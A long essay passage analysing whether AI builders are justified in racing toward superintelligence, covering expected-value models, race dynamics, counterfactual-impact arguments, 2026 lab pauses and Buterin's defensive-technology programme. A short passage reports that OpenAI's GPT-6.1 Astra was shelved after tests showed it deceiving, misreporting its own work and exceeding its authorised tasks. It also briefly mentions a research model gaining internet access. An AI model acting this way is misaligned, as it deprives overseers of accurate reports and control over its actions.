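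When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives affect Jones's results far more than extra wealth does. With γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, but halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being as she gets richer, while a longer life gives her more years to enjoy what she has. At those values of γ, a builder who puts the risk at 10% or more can't justify it with abundance alone. He has to expect AI to make people live much longer, and soon enough to benefit those bearing the risk.

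Jones also finds that poorer people should accept more risk from AI, because they gain more from growth. With γ = 2, the average American would value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, while someone who consumes ten times as much would value it at 69 times their own yearly consumption. The richer person would never switch on an AI that offered 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk.

This model implies that the heads of AI companies, who are very rich, should be among the most cautious people alive. Growiec and Prettner suspect instead that the few people likely to make the decision are unusually willing to take risks.

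Even a person with γ = 1, who would accept the gamble, should want to spend heavily on improving the odds. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with those preferences would give up 87.5% of the world's consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Spending on AI safety is close to zero by comparison. Delay can help too. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) let the planner pause, and after he corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause turned out to be warranted in some cases where it had seemed unnecessary.

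### Betting the world more than once

If value never has diminishing returns, expected-value reasoning has no natural stopping point. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, accepted this openly. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that he wanted the largest possible total of happiness. Cowen then asked whether he would take a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Cowen (2024) reprinted the bet in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

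Bankman-Fried accepted, provided the second Earth would really double the value. When Cowen suggested that playing repeatedly would end in nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so someone who cares only about that number always has a reason to play again.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
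|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 13% | 8 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | about 1 million | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the bet's expected value is 22% higher than that of not playing, but the chance that anyone has survived is about 1 in 840. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

The bet is more extreme than Bostrom's calculation, and it rests on different ethics. Bankman-Fried counted extra people as a gain, and he told Cowen that life-extension research didn't much appeal to him because creating new people is cheaper than keeping existing ones alive. Bostrom's paper gives no weight to creating new people. Someone with the middle degree of caution about years of life that Bostrom considers would also refuse even a single 51% chance of doubling her lifespan. But AI development does resemble the repeated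 game in that a company makes the decision again with each more powerful model. If each model carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 34 of them.

FTX collapsed ten months after the interview, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. The fraud makes it harder to trust a person who says he has weighed the risks and benefits on everyone's behalf. But it doesn't refute expected-value reasoning, since he had no right to gamble with his customers' money whatever the odds.

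### Future generations and other people's wishes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects most strongly to counting only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the future. In 2003, Bostrom argued that if those people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

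Giving a small weight to the interests of people not yet born would change the results a good deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. Waiting 22 years would halve that risk to 16% but reduce the life expectancy of people alive today by about a tenth, a trade many parents would probably accept.

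However, counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones shows that if the only choice is between building now and never building, those people would also benefit from longer lives. In a world with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. But when waiting makes the launch safer, people who haven't been born yet lose very little from a delay of a few decades, whereas extinction would mean they never live.

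In online discussions of the paper, Bostrom replied that he was not arguing for the person-affecting view and would not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies on its own. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that people can care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and a calculation that treats the deaths of people now alive as the only harm of extinction leaves out much of what worries people about it. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis that included future generations, but he said he might never write it.

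Häggström's other main objection is that the paper measures well-being and ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. They may want their children to grow up, their culture to continue or the world to remain one they understand. Bostrom argues that people's concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old person may want to wait for the sake of a grandchild while a young person may want to hurry for the sake of a grandparent. This answers the point about families but not the one about wanting humanity to go on.

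### What the 97% means

Häggström calls the paper's disclaimers a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He notes that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic delay model, that happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so the recommendation is not typical.

Bostrom told another critic that he never meant to show that a 97% risk was "acceptable". He said the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, and that he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. That describes the paper fairly, although its comparison with surgery could easily lead readers to conclude that such a risk is acceptable.

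A critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom allows p(doom) to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would also be justified under the simple model. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing a risky technology to proceed, even if the expected numbers are the same, and that choosing survivors by lottery would make people's lives very unequal. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't settle whether to build.

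The comparison with surgery has further problems. A heart patient chooses to risk his own life, whereas a builder who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life and makes that choice for them. A good surgeon would also ask whether there was a safer treatment. Several critics thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to the possibility that ordinary medical research, or AI tools much weaker than superintelligence, could slow ageing within a few decades. He agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, and he told his critics that progress had been slow so far.

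Death is also the worst outcome in the model, but a badly aligned or badly controlled superintelligence could keep people alive in misery. If every failure did this, and each year of misery was as bad as a year after success would be good, launching would have a positive expected value only at a risk below 49%. That is about half the risk that the simple model allows, but still well above most builders' estimates.

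### Whether builders rely on the argument

There is no good evidence that any AI builder has based a decision to continue on a calculation like Bostrom's or Jones's. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business that developers and investors such as Altman acknowledge that AI could be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That doesn't show they have weighed the benefits against the dangers. Häggström worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged to go faster, but he doesn't say that this has happened.

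Many builders probably hold a looser version of the view. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Most of the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought the benefits at least matched the risks, though they were judging AI as a whole. When Marks and Coxon explained why people who fear extinction keep building, they talked mostly about competitors. Bankman-Fried endorsed the bare calculation, but he ran a cryptocurrency exchange, not an AI company, and was talking about an imaginary bet.

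A builder who adopted Bostrom's argument might have to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If that means halving the risk each year, the optimal wait in Bostrom's basic model is about a year and a half at a starting risk of 10%, and almost three years at the 25% that Amodei gave in 2025.

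## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

If a builder decides that the world should wait a year and a half but other companies would launch anyway, waiting alone might save nobody. Many builders say they continue mainly because they expect somebody to build superintelligence whatever they do, and they would rather be the ones to build it.

The argument depends on a builder's counterfactual impact on the risk, and not on how high the risk is. Call that impact d:

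d = P(catastrophe | I take part) − P(catastrophe | I stay out).

If d is negative, taking part makes catastrophe less likely, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 90% to 88%. Some people claim only that d is zero, so joining does no harm and they can accept the salary. Others claim that d is negative, which would make joining a good deed and perhaps a duty. To support this stronger claim, they must show that rivals exist, that those rivals are more dangerous, and that their own arrival doesn't make the rivals worse.

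Suppose that several companies are racing, that whoever finishes first decides the outcome, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A more careful laboratory joins them. It has one chance in four of finishing first, and its system would carry a risk of only 12%. The total risk becomes

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 20% = 18%.

With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance that everyone dies by two percentage points would save 160 million lives in expectation. Anyone who could do that but refused just to avoid association with a dangerous industry would be making a terrible mistake.

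But the careful laboratory's entry may change how its rivals behave. A new competitor can attract more money to the field, publish results that others use, and give everybody a reason to hurry. If the rivals respond by cutting corners and their risk rises from 20% to 24%, the total is 21%, and the laboratory has made things worse by joining. Its entry leaves the total risk unchanged if the rivals' risk rises to about 22.7%. The gain can also disappear if nobody cuts corners but everybody finishes sooner. If each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and the laboratory's entry brings superintelligence forward by one year, the 18% goes back up to 20%. Two years would make it about 22%.

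The laboratory could also influence its rivals for the better. If they copied its precautions and their risk fell to 18%, the total risk would be 16.5%. Because the rivals win three times out of four in this example, a one-point change in their risk affects the total three times as much as a one-point change in the laboratory's own. Evidence that a laboratory is careful is therefore not enough to settle the question without evidence of how its rivals react.

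The argument also applies to an engineer deciding whether to work at an AI laboratory. If she declines, the laboratory will probably hire the next applicant, so she can take credit or blame only for the difference between the two of them. This reduces both the harm and the good she can do. She shouldn't dismiss the risk because she is replaceable and also claim that her safety work is indispensable, unless she has some reason to think the next applicant would be worse.

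### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lead teams to neglect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

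A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

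s = µ / (e × n),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, it chooses x / (e × (n − 1) + 1) instead. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and equals that lead divided by e. In both cases, too, the limit is 1.

When µ is 2, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster.

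| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race here becomes more dangerous with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more knowledge of where each team stands. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

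There are exceptions. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of capability (µ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's strength than to know only their own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67% with full knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

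Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss what happens if a team drops out, but we can calculate it from their formulas. Suppose five teams with enmity 0.5 know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Each sets its safety at 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If one team leaves, the other four choose total safety and the risk falls to zero. The team that left can no longer win, and another team builds the AI anyway, but by its own values leaving was still the better choice, because its expected payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.50.

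Suppose this team stays and takes every precaution while the other four keep their safety at 0.8. It still wins about 12% of the time, and the total risk is 17.6%. Its staff could truthfully say that their precautions had made the race safer, but if they had stayed out, there would have been no risk at all. I suspect this is the easiest mistake to make with the argument, because a careful laboratory naturally compares itself with a careless one in its place, when the right comparison is with a race that has one fewer laboratory.

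The example favours leaving. At an enmity of 1, a team would never leave, because it gains nothing from a rival's safe AI. All the teams also care equally about disaster, so the model can't represent a race between a careful company and a reckless one. And if a real company closed, its staff, chips and investors would probably move to its competitors. Still, the model does show that "I should build it too" doesn't follow from "others will build it", even for a team that cares only about results.

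### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover noticed that this reasoning would excuse a great deal, including working as a hired killer, since someone else would always take that job too.

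Even so, Glover didn't dismiss the argument. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, explains that he thought consequences decide whether an act is wrong, so an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. His test is to compare all the consequences of taking the job with all the consequences of refusing it, and whether the weapon gets made is only one of them.

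If the scientist refuses the job, he could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who takes his place might not have done any. Accepting would make the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, whereas refusing on principle can discredit it a little and let him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly and sabotage the programme, he has to deceive people every day, and he may start doing so outside work too. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects the next person's. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and still fewer people buy it.

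He thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a fair description of the scientist's act has to include the equally good replacement who is waiting. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the outcome would be the same as if they all refused.

Glover answered the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter with an example in which 100 bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if a thousand engineers together raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is 80 million expected deaths, each engineer's share is 80,000. This is a good reply to "I'm only one of many" but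 a poor one to "someone else would have done it", because in Glover's example nobody would have replaced a bandit who refused.

Coxon's resignation is a reasonable case on which to try the test. Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so by leaving he probably did little to slow its models. But his post reached a huge audience, and four days later Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow down. Amodei gave other reasons, so the post may not have caused the essay. Even so, the post probably affected the risk more than a few more months of pretraining work would have. Most people who resign reach a much smaller audience, though, and Glover accepted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer might be justified in taking the weapons job.

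He had less patience with people who refuse a job only to avoid being personally involved in wrongdoing. If accepting the job really would lead to fewer deaths, he thought, other people would die because of the refusal. A sincere employee of a careful AI company would say roughly the same to Coxon.

### How the builders put it

When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done his work, somebody else would have. He was looking back on decades of research, most of it done when hardly anyone expected dangerous AI soon. He called the argument an excuse, which suggests he didn't think it settled the matter.

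In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself once there is enough data and computing power. "If one company does not build it," he writes, "others will do so nearly as fast." He argues that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

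Amodei does see room for a slight slowdown. He thinks the democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying their rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. They could then spend part of that lead building more carefully, while common laws governed the race among their own companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even this remedy.

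The case for founding Anthropic goes further than saying that others would build AI anyway. In his September essay, Amodei argues that refusing to build deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast is reckless. As a middle way, Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that competitors have to compete on safety too. He calls this a race to the top. In November, Amodei added that he decided to work on AI partly because he thinks builders can change the risk. A laboratory chooses how carefully to train a model, how closely to look inside it and whether to hold it back. Amodei is claiming that d is negative, and his claim depends partly on rivals copying Anthropic.

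There is some evidence that rivals follow a company's safety commitments. Altman quickly promised to admit outside evaluators after Amodei committed Anthropic to it. So far this is only a promise, and it came in a month when the whole industry was under pressure. However, Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race. A leader can't claim as easily as a company in fifth place that the frontier would move just as fast without it, because the others are trying to catch up with its models.

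According to The Indian Express, Amodei also wants the United States to guard against the theft of models and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. But if rivals can copy the leader in this way, they would build the technology "nearly as fast" partly because the leader built it first.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon presented his work as a duty. In *roon's Heroic Duty*, a late 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that thinking constantly about risk and game theory can paralyse people. He said that at some point they should put the anxiety aside and do the right thing in front of them with all the skill they have. He added that he was young and no longer fully endorsed everything he had written on the subject.

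Roon put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, so he isn't really an example of someone who expects doom and builds anyway. The podcast host, Nathan Labenz, thought this figure rested partly on roon's confidence that the good guys would get there first. Labenz distrusts any analysis that starts by dividing people into good guys and bad guys, and he wondered whether the builders were too quickly satisfied with "better us than them". Häggström has a similar worry about Amodei. He suspects that Amodei sees himself as a kind of superhero and is driven more by ambition than by money.

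The race model gives their worry some support. A team that sees its rivals as villains has an enmity close to 1, and the table above lists five teams at 60% with that level of enmity and at 20% with half as much. Some rivals may really be dangerous, though. Anyone who would rather see AI destroy everything than see an authoritarian government control it should say so, because most people would probably disagree.

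### Is it really inevitable?

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks people in the field assume the AI race is unstoppable when they ought to argue that it is. In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", she pointed out that people have slowed or abandoned many technologies that somebody could have profited from, including human cloning and geoengineering. She also questioned whether racing is in even a selfish company's interest, because unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would die too if rushed AI killed everyone.

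A small example shows why the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Two equally matched companies value finishing first at 100, finishing second at 50 and a catastrophe at −500. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly and 20% if either one races. A company that races against a slow rival is certain to finish first. The table shows the expected value for one company in each case.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
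|---|---|---|
| Company goes slowly | 46 | −60 |
| Company races | −20 | −40 |

The company should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is going slowly or racing. Both outcomes are stable, and the companies end up in whichever one they expect. Every executive who says publicly that the race can't stop therefore gives the others more reason to race. Amodei makes the same point about doom when he calls the belief that it is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", though he writes in the same essay that the creation of powerful AI is probably inevitable.

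The builders have a good reply, which is that the table assumes both companies believe the 20% estimate. A company that puts the risk near zero expects 100 from racing against a slow rival and only 75 from going slowly, so it races whatever anyone else does. One such company with enough chips could start the race. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a laboratory that stops leaves frontier development to whoever worries least. Persuading sceptics, or binding them by law, therefore matters more than persuading people who are already frightened.

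Governments can change the payoffs for everybody. Karpf argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation affects where that is. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that no one can restrain the technology at all, but it is little evidence that a government could stop a secret programme in another country, because the models were already finished and came from a single American company.

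### What the laboratories did in 2026

In February, Anthropic used this argument to justify dropping its safety charter's pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. According to an AFP report on Coxon's resignation, the company reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

This is good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but not of what would happen if a laboratory stopped, because Anthropic gave up the promise before it was tested. The decision also counts against the race to the top. A company that hopes rivals will copy its safety measures should expect them to notice when it drops one, and that could start one of Glover's downward spirals. Anthropic could instead have promised to halt if named competitors agreed to do the same. That would have addressed its objection to pausing alone and shown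 them what it was willing to do.

OpenAI later did some of what Anthropic had thought too costly to promise. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run remained on hold afterwards. OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It accepted significant costs and delays to its research, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

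A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as a temporary halt to training the top models on tasks that involve external tools.

So a leading laboratory can stop important work by itself, at least for a while. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI made them largely to repair its own containment, which it had reason to do even without any fear of extinction. A PYMNTS headline at the time, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, presented Meta as speeding up just as OpenAI slowed down. If Meta was speeding up, OpenAI's pause may not have been the reason, but it evidently did not persuade Meta to pause as well.

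How long a company can slow down alone without being overtaken depends on its lead. If it is four months ahead of its nearest rival and drops to half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after eight months. However it spreads out the slowdown, it can delay the frontier by at most four months unless the rival slows too. Bostrom put current leads at a few months, and Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work. Pauses of a few weeks fit within a lead of a few months, so they are almost no evidence that a company could delay for a year or two alone.

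At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that safety involves a trade-off. According to The Free Press Journal, the decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference and was a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

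Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision, and the company has since presented it as policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company paces both development and release, and that its stricter requirements slow its releases. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving up a product date for safety while its rivals were free to continue. It is weaker evidence about the race to superintelligence, because OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait: customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI also kept the model and everything it had learned from training it, and people who fear recursive self-improvement worry at least as much about how companies use such models internally.

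The laboratories' other response was to ask for a slowdown that would bind everyone. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), Anthropic called in early June for the industry to slow or suspend development. In late July, Amodei signed the employees' letter to the US government in favour of slowing AI development, though six months earlier he had called substantial slowing untenable. The change in his position was partial, since he had always allowed for a modest slowdown and still opposes a halt. But by September he was writing that the industry must slow down, and his two main rivals publicly agreed.

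The signatories were asking for coordination, and many of them probably thought that one company couldn't slow down alone. But their letter weakens the claim that rivals would never agree to slow down. If people at the competing companies all say that they want to go slower together, then "they would build it anyway" partly describes a failure to reach an agreement, and each company has some responsibility for trying to reach one.

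An agreement to slow AI development will be difficult to reach. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that competition law may forbid companies to agree on a pace, that Chinese firms are strong competitors, and that investors may not like slower growth. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

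Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, including China. If he is right, they could slow down together for much longer than either could alone, because the limit would be their lead over third place rather than the few months between them. They would need permission from the competition authorities to do this, but they wouldn't need a treaty with China.

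## Building defences: Ethereum developers and d/acc

AI companies can pause a training run or press for an agreement to slow down. Ethereum's developers don't train frontier models, so those who worry about AI must ask whether anything they build could make other people's AI less dangerous. Vitalik Buterin thinks some of their work could, and d/acc, or defensive acceleration, is his programme for building such technology.

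### How p(doom) reached the crypto industry

In September 2022, the FTX-backed Future Fund published three of its own probabilities about AI and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them to a set threshold.

| Proposition | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
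| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Larger shifts could earn up to $1.5 million. If the 15% also holds for AGI that arrives as late as 2100, the fund's figures imply a 60% × 15%, or 9%, chance of catastrophe from loss of control. An essay that moved the 15% to either prize threshold would have cut that to about 4% or raised it to 21%. The contest rewarded persuasion, since nobody could have checked in time whether a winner was right. It was still a sensible use of money, because the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and half a million dollars is little to spend to learn that an assumption behind those grants is wrong by a factor of two.

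FTX collapsed that November, before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes for six winners, partly to encourage people who had already started entries to publish them.

Many more people in crypto first heard about the subject on a podcast. Bankless, a show about Ethereum and digital finance, interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2023 and released the episode as "We're All Gonna Die". Yudkowsky told the hosts that he expected superintelligence to kill everybody. He argued that people normally learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive a failed attempt to align a superintelligence. The interview left listeners with very little they could do about his prediction, but nine months later Buterin proposed defensive technologies they could build.

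### Buterin's middle position

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, an investor who puts the risk from AI at zero. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology is usually wonderful and that delaying it does great harm, but he thought AI was an exception that called for unusual care.

Buterin explained how d/acc differs from accelerationism and pessimism in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In the accelerationists' picture, a bear is chasing a boy down a single road towards a bright castle, so he only has to run. In the pessimists' picture, there is no bear and the road leads to a dark castle, so he should stop. In Buterin's picture, the bear is still there but the road forks, with a castle at the end of each branch, so the boy has to keep moving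 and choose which branch to take.

Buterin treats AI as an exception because it may have more in common with a new species that displaces a less capable one, often brutally, than with the printing press, which frightened people but turned out well. He also fears governments' use of AI. He pointed out that Russia has let protests go ahead, identified the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and sent the police to their doors weeks later.

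In 2023 he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at about 10%. By the 2024 interview he had lowered it to 8% or 9%, mainly because AI seemed to have improved less in the previous year than in the year before. People now usually quote his estimate as about 12%. The slowdown that reassured him didn't last, so a rise makes sense, though differences this small mean little for an estimate of this kind.

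Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, called a p(doom) of around 10% almost the most inconvenient one to have. The benefits of AI would easily outweigh a risk of one in 10,000, and carrying on would be crazy at one in two, but at 10% it is hard to tell whether to continue. Buterin compared this to Covid. He thought everyone would have agreed to close everything down if it had killed 45% of those infected, and nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu.

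Part of d/acc's appeal is that it depends much less on someone's P(doom) estimate. Clean indoor air and secure software are worth having whether the risk is 1% or 50%, so Buterin's position is easier to defend than that of an engineer who trains frontier models.

Wiblin's cynical explanation for the essay's popularity was that Buterin hadn't picked a side. Buterin replied that people choose what to build as well as how fast, and that many builders care about more than profit. He said they want to save the world, and each wants "to be the one that does the saving". If he is right, telling them to stop is less effective than giving them something useful to do.

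### Attack and defence

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, describes the core idea as shifting the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. A small model shows why those two aims might go together. Let n be the number of people able to carry out a catastrophic attack, a the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s the share of attempts that defences stop. The yearly chance that at least one attack succeeds is

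1 − (1 − a × (1 − s))^n.

Suppose 10,000 people could start a pandemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. Without defences, the risk is 9.5% a year. A government could reduce it to 1% by keeping the necessary equipment from 90% of those people, which would probably require extensive surveillance. Defences that stopped 90% of attacks would reduce the risk by the same amount and leave all 10,000 people free to work. But if the equipment became cheap enough for 100,000 people to own, the risk would return to 9.5%, and the defences would have to stop 99% of attacks to bring it back to 1%.

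People who can defend themselves easily have less need of a ruler who watches everyone. When attack is easier than defence, Buterin expects a period of war that ends with the strongest in charge. He contrasts places that are easy to defend, such as Switzerland or an island, with the open steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. Geography is only a rough guide, and strong defences can also help rulers, as castles helped feudal lords to dominate everyone outside them. Buterin mentions castles as the kind of defence he doesn't want, and insists that protective tools be widely available.

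His examples fall into four areas.

| Area | Threat | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Natural or engineered pandemics | Wastewater monitoring, filtered air, pocket virus detectors, open-source vaccines |
| Computer security | Hacking | Formal verification, sandboxing, secure hardware |
| Information | Lies and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |
| Physical infrastructure | War, disaster, power cuts | Solar panels and batteries |

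Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Sandboxing confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of the computer. Community Notes, a feature of X, adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree with each other rate the correction helpful, so no central editor has to decide what is true.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that these tools stop. Suppose each infected person would infect four others. If filtered air halves that to two, and 60% of people then avoid passing on the virus because a detector warned them to wear a mask or stay at home, each infected person infects an average of 0.8 others. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases per round would fall to about 107. With filtered air alone, they would rise to more than a million. No single measure has to be perfect, and nobody has to force the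 other 40% to take part.

The essay soon inspired Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, to launch a programme for defensive technology. The programme covered founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

### Liability and a pause button

AI safety researchers made the criticism that Buterin found most compelling. They argued that his list of defences would be fine if strong AI were half a century away, but that AGI might come in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, accelerating the good technologies would not be enough, and somebody would have to slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin responded with two proposals in his 2025 essay.

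Buterin's first proposal is legal liability, which he prefers to detailed rules because such rules go out of date. For example, a 2024 California bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. Buterin would make users liable for the harm they cause with AI, so that they demand systems that follow instructions. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also make the companies that build and offer the systems liable. More unusually, he suggests that the owners of any equipment an AI hacks share the liability, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security.

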